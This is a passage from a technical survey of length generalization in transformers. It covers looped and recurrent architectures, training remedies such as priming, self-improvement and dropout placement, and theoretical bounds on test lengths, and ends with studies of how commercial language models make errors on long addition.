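Adding $E$ in every loop keeps the original input available. Fan and colleagues used no positional encoding, and their model outputs all its answer tokens at once after the last loop.

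The training examples contain the question, the answer and the number of loops, but no intermediate results. The same weights must produce the right answer after seven loops for a 7-bit string and after eight loops for an 8-bit string. Fan and colleagues expected this requirement to push the block towards learning a single step that works for any number of loops.

A transformer that loops one block a variable number of times was nearly perfect on parity beyond 40 bits after training on strings of up to 20 bits. On addition and copying, it was still almost perfect at 10 digits or symbols beyond the training length, where an ordinary transformer with 20 times as many layers as the block failed. A model that always looped 20 times and wrote its answer one token at a time did better than the ordinary transformer on these two tasks, but worse than the model with a variable number of loops.

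The designer has to know how many steps the task takes. A scratchpad requires more information, because the training data must contain every intermediate result.

### When to stop

For their main results, Fan and colleagues gave the model the correct number of loops during the test as well. They also tried running the model for a fixed maximum number of loops and then choosing the loop at which it was most confident in its answer. This worked well when they chose one loop count for all test inputs of the same length. Choosing separately for each input worked almost as well on tasks where the answer stops changing after enough loops, such as addition and copying, but less well on tasks where further loops keep changing it.

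*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* shows that the original training method is unreliable. The experiments used the same design, with 32 training runs on binary addition and 18 on each of three other tasks, all on lengths below 20. When the number of loops always equalled the length, runs that did equally well on lengths seen in training differed widely on longer inputs. Average accuracy on addition was already below 90% at 25 digits, even when the test used the true answer to pick the best loop count for each sum. A single new run may therefore be unlikely to match the near-perfect results of Fan and colleagues.

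The proposed explanation is that the loop count always matches the length in training, so the model can learn to depend on this. One remedy is to pick a random loop count within 5 of the length. The model then has to give the right answer to a 12-digit sum after 10 loops or 15, which favours steps that leave a finished answer unchanged.

The other remedy is to learn when to stop looping. A small additional network assigns a probability to each loop count. The training procedure samples one count, measures the loss at that count, and makes counts with lower losses more probable. At test time, the model uses the most probable count, up to 30.

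The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on lengths from 20 to 60, with each method using its own stopping rule.

| Loops during training | Addition | Dyck-1 | Listing the unique symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8 | 51.8 | 24.4 | 33.0 |
| Equal to the length | 14.3 | 34.2 | 64.5 | 43.8 |
| Random, within 5 of the length | 29.6 | 85.4 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
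| Learned | 39.2 | 93.2 | 77.5 | 41.3 |

Both remedies also reduced the variation between runs. On addition, using the best loop count for each sum, the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.9 percentage points with the length rule to 5.9 with random counts and 2.7 with learned stopping. On copying, learned stopping gave the smallest spread but was less accurate than random counts.

The limit of 30 loops does not explain the low scores on addition. Allowing up to $n + 2$ loops and using the true answer to pick the best count only raises the learned method's average from 39.2% to 45.0%. So on most of the failed sums, the model didn't reach the right answer at any of those loops.

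### Looping through a series of swaps

State tracking is a natural test for looped models because each extra update to the state adds a step. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the final arrangement of five coloured balls after 2 to 10 swaps. Each swap was a single token, the models had no positional encoding, and the looped models ran one loop per swap. The table gives the percentage of completely correct arrangements, averaged over three runs; random guessing would score 0.8%.

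| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 separate layers | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 or less |
| 1 layer, looped | 90.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 12 separate layers, twice as wide | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 or less |
| 4 layers, twice as wide, looped | 99.4 | 35.1 | 0.2 |

The first two models took about the same amount of computation to train, and both were perfect on 2 to 10 swaps. Looping helped much more than adding separate layers, but all of the models failed beyond 40 swaps.

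The fall is too steep to come from errors accumulating at a constant rate. If 90.6% of arrangements are right after about 15 swaps, the same error rate per swap would leave about 82% right after 30, but the looped layer got 4.6% right on 20 to 40 swaps. Something about the longer inputs must make the individual steps less reliable. The cause may be that attention spreads over more tokens, but the experiment doesn't test this.

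The result also depends heavily on the input format. When Jung and colleagues spelled out each swap in several tokens, the looped layer without a positional encoding never learned the task. With sinusoidal positions, it was perfect on the training lengths but got only 0.3% right on 11 to 19 swaps. In the one-token format, adding sinusoidal positions lowered accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. The 90.6% result is therefore weak evidence about how the layer would handle swaps described in ordinary sentences.

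Running more loops than in training helped a little at first. In one run of another looped model, using 25% more loops than swaps raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but accuracy fell back to 24.4% with three times as many loops as swaps. On 40 to 80 swaps, no number of loops changed accuracy much.

### Passing a state from token to token

A model can also repeat computation along the sequence, as a recurrent network does. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, divided eight layers into two groups. The first group, the encoder, processes all the input tokens in parallel. The second, the decoder, processes them in order and feeds its result for each token into the next one:

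$$u_t = e_t + 0.1\, g_t \odot W s_{t-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is the encoder's vector for token $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the decoder's rescaled final vector for the previous token, and $u_t$ is what the decoder receives. $W$ is a learned matrix, and the gate $g_t$ sets how much of each entry to let through. Information from the first token can therefore pass through more layers as the input grows, although each token passes through only eight layers.

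Models using two of the five ways of dividing the layers, trained on parity with 3 to 40 bits, reached 100% accuracy at 256 bits in all three runs. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 50%, which is chance. On series of swaps, the model with four decoder layers was trained on 32 swaps and got the final arrangement right 97% of the time after 256 swaps, compared with under 1% for the ordinary transformer. At 512 swaps, the four-decoder-layer model's average accuracy fell to 56%, with large differences between runs.

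The feedback is clearly responsible for these gains, because without it accuracy on parity and swaps was at chance from 64 bits or swaps onwards. When the state was updated only once every four tokens, accuracy was still 99% on 64-bit parity but fell from 100% to 20% on 64 swaps.

Ordinary recurrent networks can also solve parity on inputs far longer than those they were trained on. The new result shows that a transformer gains this ability when it has a running state, but it also gains the main drawback of recurrence, which is that the decoder can't process the tokens of a known input in parallel. In a timing test on ordinary processors, training steps ran more than four times as fast without the feedback.

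A running state also doesn't solve every task. When each operation could be any of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, instead of a single swap, accuracy stayed near chance. On addition, after training on up to 8 digits, all the designs got an average of 15% to 17% of answer tokens right at 32 digits, even though the test supplied the correct earlier tokens. The ordinary transformer did no worse. Adding long numbers requires matching up their digits. Position coupling and Abacus embeddings help with that, but these models used neither.

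### Adding a few long examples

The simplest change to the training is to include some longer inputs. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi et al., 2023) found that relative position encodings let models trained on 5-digit addition add 15-digit numbers, but failed for multiplication. Adding 10 to 50 long multiplications to a training set of 5-digit by 3-digit problems, which the paper calls priming, let the models multiply 35-digit numbers by 3-digit numbers.

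So few examples could hardly teach multiplication on their own. The model presumably learns most of the procedure from the short problems and needs the long ones only to learn to apply it at greater length. The number of long examples required grows with the logarithm of the training set's size, so a much larger set of short problems requires only slightly more long ones.

Priming is easy when a few long problems with correct answers are available. But these examples also raise the maximum training length, so success at 35 digits is not strictly length generalization from 5 digits.

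### Training on the model's own answers

A model that can already solve slightly longer problems can produce the long examples itself. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, applied this idea to a small transformer with 14 million parameters and no positional encoding. For addition with all numbers written in reverse, the procedure was as follows:

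1. Train the model on 2 million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits.
2. Have the model answer 50,000 random sums with 17 digits.
3. Add these answers to the training data without checking them, and train for another 1,500 steps, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with numbers one digit longer.

This continued until accuracy was nearly perfect at 100 digits, which took 84 rounds. In a similar experiment on copying, a model that started with correct examples of 1 to 10 digits could copy strings of more than 120 digits after about 100 rounds.

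Wrong answers can harm later rounds because they become training examples. Lee and colleagues found that each model's accuracy on sums one digit longer was usually lower than the accuracy of the generated answers from the round before. Small losses add up over many rounds. If each round were 99% as accurate as the one before, only 43% of answers would be right after 84 rounds. At 99.9%, 92% would be right.

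Harder tasks therefore need a filter. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded any answer much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. When the model started from 10-digit addition in the normal order, its accuracy collapsed within ten rounds without the filter. With the filter, it was more than 98% accurate at all lengths up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

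Multiplication also required a voting filter, for which Lee and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. This raised the accuracy of the training answers for 5-digit by 6-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters, models that started with correct examples of up to 5 by 5 digits, including the intermediate steps, were nearly perfect at 9 by 9 digits after 31 rounds. Without any filter, they reached only 13.7% accuracy at 6 by 6 digits after seven rounds.

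Both filters miss some wrong answers. The length filter keeps an answer with one wrong digit if its length is right, and voting can't remove a mistake that most of the models share. Voting may also discard more of the hard problems, because the models disagree on those more often. For addition, the generated problems had random digits, so very few contained a long chain of carries. A model could go through all 84 rounds without learning to handle such chains.

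Self-improvement also extends the length limit without removing it. After 60 rounds, the model for normal-order addition had trained on its own answers to 70-digit sums, and Lee and colleagues report strong results up to 75 digits. It was therefore generalizing by about five digits, about as far as each earlier round had required. Handling 200-digit sums would require continuing the rounds almost to that length.

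Training on longer sequences can still be worthwhile, because it often also improves the model's performance on sequences longer than those in training. With *Position Coupling*, for example, models trained to add numbers of up to 160 digits could add numbers of up to 500 digits.

### Training beside a longer task

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one model on several related synthetic tasks at once, with short examples of the main task and longer examples of an auxiliary one. The model then solved the main task up to the lengths of the auxiliary examples. The researchers found this transfer in three groups of tasks.

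This is useful when long examples are easy to produce for one task but not for another. It comes closer to length generalization than priming does, because the model never trains on a long example of the main task. But the model still trains on long inputs from the other task, which give it practice with later positions, larger distances, and any steps the two tasks share. The lengths it can handle still depend on the longest inputs in the training data.

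### Training for too long

Continued training on inputs of a fixed length can make a model worse on longer ones. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained language models with 400 million parameters on texts of 2,000 tokens. They repeatedly tested the models at lengths of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on RULER, a set of tests based largely on finding information in long inputs.

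With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, results on these longer texts were best after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, the best score was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but the score had fallen by almost half when training ended at 80,000. Vasylenko and colleagues call this overfitting to the training length. Weight decay normally protects against overfitting, so it is surprising that it made this kind worse.

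Dropout helped more. It sets a random fraction $p$ of the entries in a vector to zero during training and divides the rest by $1 - p$, so that the average stays the same. Transformers usually apply dropout to a layer's output just before adding it to the vector that runs through the network, and a normalization step then rescales the sum, $x$. Dropout keeps the average of the entries the same but increases their average square, so the normalization divides by too large a number. The average signal that reaches the next layer in training is smaller than in normal use by a factor of approximately

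$$\left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average square of the entries in the layer's output divided by that of the entries in the sum $x$, both measured without dropout. For $p = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the factor is 0.91. Applying dropout after the normalization, directly before the next matrix multiplication, avoids this difference.

Vasylenko and colleagues tested both placements on SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They started from a version trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, limited attention in its RoPE layers to the most recent 4,000 tokens, and continued training at the same length. The table gives scores out of 100 for finding a single hidden fact and for RULER as a whole, with $p = 0.3$ for dropout.

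| Continued training | Hidden fact, 8K tokens | Hidden fact, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Without weight decay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 82.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |

The model found a hidden fact at 64 times the training length, but its gain on the broader test was much smaller. Dropout also lowered the RULER score at the training length by about 9 points. Removing weight decay made no difference here, perhaps because most of the training was already done.

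These experiments concern language modelling and retrieval, where much of a longer input may be irrelevant to the answer. They don't show that training with dropout would help a transformer add longer numbers or track more swaps. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that dropout severely harmed their addition models on longer sums. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this harm to where dropout is usually placed. They found that applying dropout after normalization improved copying on longer strings, but that result was in Mamba2, a recurrent architecture, so it remains unclear whether this placement would help a transformer with addition.

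## How long the tested inputs must be for a guarantee

Correct answers on every possible input of up to $N$ tokens prove nothing about inputs of $N + 1$ tokens unless something limits the rules the model could have learned. Even if the size of the rule is limited, the input length that tests must reach can be exponential in that size. For example, for strings of a's and b's, the rules "accept everything" and "accept if there are fewer than 1,000 a's" agree on every string shorter than 1,000 symbols and first disagree on a string of 1,000 a's. The second rule is still short, because the number 1,000 takes only ten binary digits. With 20 digits the constant could be about a million, and with 30 about a billion, so each extra digit doubles the length that a test would have to reach.

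### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, turn this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}_c$ be the set of all rules that have a description of size at most $c$. The length complexity of this set is the shortest input length up to which any two different rules in it disagree at least once:

$$N(\mathcal{F}_c) = \min\{\, n : \text{for all } f \neq f' \text{ in } \mathcal{F}_c \text{ some } x \text{ with } |x| \le n \text{ has } f(x) \neq f'(x) \,\}$$

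If the correct rule and the learned rule both belong to $\mathcal{F}_c$ and agree on all inputs up to this length, they are the same rule, so they agree at every length. With any shorter limit, at least two different rules in $\mathcal{F}_c$ give identical answers on all the data, and a learner can only guess which one is correct.

The slides for *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* illustrate this with finite automata, which are machines that read one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of states. Suppose a two-state automaton accepts the empty string, accepts a and rejects b. Four different rules fit these answers, and two more strings separate them:

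| Rule for accepting a string | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|
| It has an even number of b's | reject | accept |
| It has no b's | reject | reject |
| Its last symbol is not b | accept | reject |
| It ends in an even number of b's (or none) | accept | accept |

According to Chen and colleagues, strings of up to $2c - 2$ symbols are enough to identify any automaton with up to $c$ states. For a two-state automaton, this means strings of up to two symbols.

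The first rule in the table is parity, which is hard for transformers. Someone who knew that the rule had only two states could identify it from seven short strings. The length needed for a guarantee therefore depends on which other rules are possible, as well as on the task.

The guarantee applies to a trained network only if the set of possible rules includes the one the network computes. Chen and colleagues study an idealized learner that returns the simplest rule consistent with its data, so the size of the correct rule sets the limit $c$. Ordinary training may produce a much more complicated rule, and $c$ must then be large enough to cover it.

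### When the length can be calculated

There are only finitely many rules of size at most $c$, so their length complexity $N(\mathcal{F}_c)$ is always finite. Finding its value is harder. A computable bound is a procedure that takes $c$ and returns a number at least as large as $N(\mathcal{F}_c)$. Chen and colleagues proved that such a procedure exists exactly when there is a procedure that decides whether two programs define the same rule.

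Given a computable bound on input length, anyone can compare two programs by running both on every string up to that length. If their outputs always match, the programs define the same rule.

Conversely, if a procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, we can use it to compute the length complexity. We list all pairs of programs of size at most $c$ and discard the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, we try longer and longer strings until the two programs disagree, which must happen eventually. The length of the longest string needed for any pair gives the length complexity.

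For some kinds of rule, mathematicians already knew that no procedure can decide equivalence. Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets, are one example, so they have no computable bound. For C-RASP, the language of counting programs that predicts fairly well where transformers generalize, Chen and colleagues found bounds for two restricted classes:

| Class of programs | Measure of size | Sufficient length |
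|---|---|---|
| One layer | constants up to $T$ | on the order of $T^2$ |
| Two layers, restricted | constants up to $T$, with $K$ conditions in the first layer | $T^{O(K)}$ |

The one-layer programs read a string of $n$ bits containing $k$ ones and accept it if

$$a k - b n - d > 0$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are whole numbers between $-T$ and $T$, and $a$ is positive. A rough argument explains the $T^2$. On a graph of $k$ against $n$, each program accepts the points above a straight line. If two such lines have different slopes, the slopes differ by at least $1/T^2$, and the lines cross within about $2T^2$ symbols, if at all. After another $T^2$ symbols they are at least 1 apart, so a whole number lies between them. A string with that number of ones is accepted by one program and rejected by the other.

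In the two-layer class, each first-layer condition checks whether more than a certain fraction of the bits so far are ones. The second layer counts how often each condition has held and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of the string's length. For $T = 10$ and $K = 5$, $T^K$ is 100,000, and the bound allows a larger exponent. Chen and colleagues suspect that inputs of length roughly $T^K$ are necessary, but they have not proved it.

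These two-layer programs cannot add a constant to a comparison, so they can't express some simple rules. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that they can't recognize balanced brackets with a fixed depth limit, because that requires checking that, for example, at most four brackets are open at once. Full C-RASP can recognize them with two layers.

### Why no general bound exists from two layers on

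The main theorem of *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* is that full C-RASP has no computable length bound, even for programs with two layers. For any computable formula, there are two programs of some size $c$ that agree on every string up to the length the formula gives for $c$ but disagree on a longer one.

The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no such procedure exists. The proof turns each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string encodes a solution. The program is equivalent to "reject everything" exactly when the equation has no solution. With a computable length bound, one could check this by running the program on finitely many strings, which would solve Hilbert's problem.

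To build the program, the proof first splits the equation into steps of the form $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$. The number of times a letter occurs in the string stands for the value of a variable. The first two kinds of step only require the program to compare counts, but multiplication needs a trick. For $2 \times 3 = 6$, the string is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

(the spaces are only for readability). It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program must check that every block of z's is as long as the block of x's, but it can only count from the start of the string. The capital letters solve this problem by cancelling the earlier blocks:

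| Point in the string | x's so far | z's so far | Z's so far | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First y | 2 | 2 | 0 | z's minus Z's equals x's |
| First Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | z's equal Z's |
| Second y | 2 | 4 | 2 | z's minus Z's equals x's |
| Second Y | 2 | 4 | 4 | z's equal Z's |
| Third y | 2 | 6 | 4 | z's minus Z's equals x's |
| Third Y | 2 | 6 | 6 | z's equal Z's |

These conditions must hold at every y and every Y. The program checks this by counting the positions where they fail. This counting requires a second layer, as in the bracket program. The full program joins the strings for all the steps with separators and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

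Even a short equation can produce a very long string. The slides give the example $x^4 + y^4 + z^4 = w^4$, which has the solution $x = 95{,}800$, $y = 217{,}519$, $z = 414{,}560$ and $w = 422{,}481$. The encoding writes each intermediate result as that many letters, so $w^4$ alone takes about $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ letters.

The theorem also applies to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, because these transformers recognize exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs. It implies that no formula can give, for every task with a C-RASP program, the length of training inputs that Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires.

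### Fixed precision makes the bound exponential

Computers also round inside attention, which changes the result. When attention spreads evenly over enough tokens, each weight becomes too small to represent and rounds to zero. A transformer with this rounding can count up to a fixed limit, but it can't compare two counts that both keep growing, so it can't decide majority at every length.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that these weaker models do have a computable bound. For precision $p$, vectors with $d$ entries and $L$ layers, the length complexity is at most

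$$2^{\text{poly}(p,\,d,\,L)}$$

where "poly" stands for some polynomial. The exponential comes from counting. A transformer of this kind is equivalent to a program that compares counts only with constants. The condition "at least three a's" can be spelled out as "there is an a, with another a before it, and another before that". For 1,000 a's, a ten-digit constant turns into 1,000 nested clauses, so the spelled-out formula can be exponentially longer than the program. An older result in logic says that if any string satisfies such a formula, then one whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula does too. Applied to the formula "exactly one of these two programs accepts", this gives the bound.

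In the worst case, the required length cannot be much shorter. A one-layer transformer with precision $p$ can recognize strings that contain at least $2^p$ a's. It rejects every shorter string, so tests on those strings cannot distinguish it from a model that rejects everything. This threshold is 65,536 symbols for $p = 16$ and about 4.3 billion for $p = 32$.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give a different reason why a bound exists. As a fixed-precision transformer without positional encodings reads a string, its memory can gain new kinds of information but never loses any, so its state can change only a limited number of times and never returns to an earlier one. Combining two such transformers to compare them gives a machine with the same property. If the two ever disagree, the combined machine can reach a disagreement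 through a chain of changes that repeats no state, so the two must disagree on some string no longer than the longest such chain.

Their bound on the length of this chain is the smaller of two numbers, one of which contains the factor

$$|\mathbb{F}|^{D_h + 1}$$

where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values the number format can represent and $D_h$ is the number of entries in each attention head's vectors. With a 16-bit format and 64 entries, this factor is about $10^{313}$. The other number doesn't depend on the width of the model, and for a two-letter alphabet it grows only with the square of the number of layers, but it contains a constant that depends on the number format. Henry and colleagues say that their bounds describe rates of growth and don't yet give realistic lengths for particular models.

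### When short inputs can stand in for long ones

Bounds become more manageable if a model's behaviour on any long input can be reproduced on a short one. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, build their proofs on this idea. Let $f$ be the correct function and $g$ the learned one. For any long input $x$, they construct a short input $z$ that has almost the same effect on both:

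$$f(x) \approx f(z) \approx g(z) \approx g(x)$$

The middle step holds because $f$ and $g$ agree on short inputs. If a one-layer model only averages over all its tokens, a string of a million bits with 37% ones gives the same average as a string of 100 bits with 37 ones. Testing the short string therefore covers the long one too.

For one-layer transformers with $p$ bits of precision, a sufficient training length is

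$$N = O\!\left(\max\left\{ 2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{L^2 \Delta^7 s^6 \tau^2}{\varepsilon^2} \right\}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, $L$ measures the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the number of positions after which the position vectors repeat, $s$ is the vocabulary size, $\tau$ is the distance over which relative position affects attention, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error makes the second term four times as large, and doubling the vocabulary size makes it 64 times as large.

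The first term comes from rounding. These models multiply attention scores by $\log n$, so a token whose score is $\gamma$ below the highest gets $n^{-\gamma}$ times as much weight. Once $n$ exceeds $2^{p/\gamma}$, this ratio is below $2^{-p}$ and rounds to zero. With $p = 8$ bits and $\gamma = 0.5$, the threshold is 65,536 tokens. Beyond it, the model averages only over the tokens with the highest score, and a shorter string can reproduce their proportions. Izzo and colleagues note that attention may become this selective much earlier, and then only the second term would matter.

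Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer models with unlimited precision, in which the short string consists of stretches sampled from the long one. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. It is compatible with the theorem that two layers have no computable bound, because they assume that the feed-forward parts of the model respond smoothly to small changes. A C-RASP program sometimes has to distinguish exact equality from a difference of one, and all known ways of building such programs into transformers use a component whose output can jump, such as rounding or layer normalization.

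Their guarantee is also weaker than exact agreement, because it only ensures that the outputs of $f$ and $g$ stay close. That is enough when the answer is an average, but for a yes-or-no question such as majority, close outputs can fall on opposite sides of the threshold when the vote is nearly tied.

Izzo and colleagues trained small transformers on averaging tasks, such as reporting the share of ones among every fifth bit. As the test inputs got longer, the error levelled off, and it levelled off at a lower value when the training inputs had been longer. A flat error curve is therefore a reasonable sign that a model trained on such a task will handle longer inputs. It is much weaker evidence for a task such as parity, where changing one bit can reverse the answer.

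A guarantee about average error also requires assuming that long inputs resemble short ones. If all inputs up to some length use one set of tokens and all longer inputs use another, training on the short ones provides no information about the long ones. The switch could happen at any length, so no bound is possible without such an assumption.

### Long strings with short descriptions

A test that must reach 1,000 symbols doesn't have to include every string of that length. There are about $2 \times 10^{301}$ binary strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the one that separates the two rules at the start of this section can be described as "a, 1,000 times". Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, generalize this example using a compressed form in which any repeated piece can be written once, with the number of repetitions. They prove that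 if two programs for fixed-precision transformers, or two one-layer C-RASP programs, are not equivalent, they disagree on some string whose compressed description is only polynomially longer than the programs.

The result reduces the number of strings needed from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program, but the string itself may still be exponentially long, so tests must reach the same length as before. The result also gives testers a good reason to include long strings made of a few repeated pieces. Random strings almost never have this form, and repetitive strings have already exposed failures in models that copied random strings well.

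Zetzsche and colleagues also use their bound to explain why some tasks with C-RASP programs are harder than others. They compare two tasks that involve a limit $k$:

| Task | Size of the program | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more than $k$ a's? | grows with $\log k$ | polynomial in $k$ |
| Is the number of a's even and at most $2k$? | grows with $k$ | exponential in $k$ |

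The second program has to check each even number separately. But both tasks have a program for every $k$, so a theory based only on whether a program exists does not distinguish between them. In experiments, four-layer transformers reached at least 93.8% accuracy on the first task for every $k$ from 2 to 64, on strings two to three times as long as those in training. On the second task, they failed at moderate values of $k$.

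The results fit the theory but don't confirm it. The exponential number is an upper limit on the examples needed, and Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge that fewer might be enough. Transformers also have trouble learning parity at a single length, so the failures may come from training rather than a lack of examples.

### Longer examples or more of them

In practice, a model sees only a sample of the possible short inputs. Henry and colleagues therefore bound its error using both the number of training examples, $N$, and their maximum length, $K$. Suppose the training strings are random strings over $s$ symbols, and let $C$ be the length up to which exact agreement would guarantee agreement everywhere. With high probability, the share of wrong answers on random strings of any greater length is then at most

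$$\frac{B}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\!\left[\text{Binomial}\left(K, \tfrac{1}{s}\right) \ge C\right]$$

where $B$ depends on the sizes of the correct and the learned model. The factor $a(K)$ is a lower limit on the share of training strings that get all the way through the chain of changes, and so show how the rule behaves on long inputs. The next table works this out for two symbols and $C = 20$.

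| Maximum training length $K$ | $a(K)$ | Examples needed, relative to very long strings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 1,048,576 |
| 25 | 0.0020 | 490 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 0.997 | 1.0 |

If the length is below 20, no number of examples gives a guarantee. Increasing it from 20 to 40 cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 590,000. Beyond 40, longer strings bring almost no benefit, and it is better to use the same number of tokens for more examples.

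In one of their experimental tasks, for example, the model must decide whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. Only about one random 15-letter string in 335,000 contains all of them, but about 92% of random 75-letter strings do. A training set of short strings will therefore contain almost no examples of the event the model must detect. Henry and colleagues trained transformers on this and two other kinds of task, then tested them at five times the training length. Training on fewer but longer strings often gave better accuracy for the same total number of tokens.

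The bound covers only random strings, so a model can meet it and still fail on every input that contains some rare pattern. For example, a model that adds numbers could meet the bound but fail on every sum with a long carry.

### What a tester can conclude

For a trained transformer of ordinary size, tests alone can't guarantee correct behavior at every length. The required inputs are far too long to test, and even at modest lengths there are too many inputs to test them all, since there are about $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ strings of up to 40 bits. A claim based on tests should therefore state the greatest length tested and the kinds of input used.

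The bounds have to cover every rule in a class, including those with an arbitrary constant such as 1,000, so they do not imply that a model that passes a test is likely to fail on slightly longer inputs. If the training strings are all shorter than 100 symbols, they give no evidence for that constant, and a learner that prefers simple rules would choose "accept everything". How strongly ordinary training favours simple rules is an empirical question.

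These results also don't rule out a proof about one particular model. The undecidability theorem excludes a single procedure that works for every pair of programs, but a person can often prove that a given program is correct. Chiang and Cholak did this for a parity transformer whose weights they set by hand. Such a proof uses the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on how long the tested inputs were. However, trained weights are much harder to analyse than weights set by hand.

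The undecidability theorem doesn't strictly apply to real hardware, which has finite precision, but inputs as long as the exponential bound requires are still far too long to test. Finite precision also means that some tasks have no solution that is correct at every length. For example, a proof that a fully rounded transformer without outside memory computes majority correctly can only cover inputs up to some maximum length.

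## Testing large language models

Developers of commercial language models rarely publish their training data, so an outside tester usually can't tell whether a 50-digit sum is longer than any the model was trained on. A test can still show how accuracy changes with length, but a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove a failure of length generalization.

### What else changes with length

In most small-model experiments, every digit is a separate token, but the tokenizers that split text for commercial models often group digits. GPT-5's tokenizer takes three digits at a time from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78, while 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789. The token 456 represents 45,600 in the first number and 456,000 in the second. Adding one digit to a number can therefore change the values its other tokens represent.

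Many models also reason in a scratchpad, sometimes hidden, before they reply. The scratchpad counts toward the output limit, the largest number of tokens a model may write. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count repeated symbols. In 2,041 of 45,287 replies, the model reached the output limit before answering. If a test scores such replies as wrong, part of any drop in accuracy may come from the limit.

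A provider may even serve a different model from the one it advertises. Dai and Fan caught one reseller doing this by comparing wrong answers, which are distinctive enough to identify a model. All eight Claude names they tested there led to the same model, and three GPT names and two Grok names led to one small OpenAI model. The reseller's operator later confirmed this.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

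*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested addition on six models from 2024 and 2025. The test used 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." A reply counted as correct if any number in it was the correct sum. Accuracy still fell well below 100% on long numbers for all six models, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits.

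Many of the mistakes took one of two simple forms. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. In 352 + 246 = 598, the tens add up to 9, and a wrong carry would give 698.

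| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that fit one of the two forms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to three | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to three | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to three | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | one | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | one | 55.6% |

Wrong answers are unlikely to look like misalignments or close carry errors by chance. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. A random wrong digit would look like a close carry error only about 2% of the time. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

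GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three and its tokenizer therefore left no shorter group at the end. The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit cycle, and these models most often shifted a number by exactly three places. The models with one digit per token didn't show this cycle, but they made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping digits can't be the only cause. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help with alignment, and that mixing tokens of different lengths hurts it.

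Because of this cycle, testing GPT-5 only at 30, 60 and 90 digits would overestimate its accuracy at other lengths. Comparing 99 digits with 100 could make an effect of tokenization look like an effect of length.

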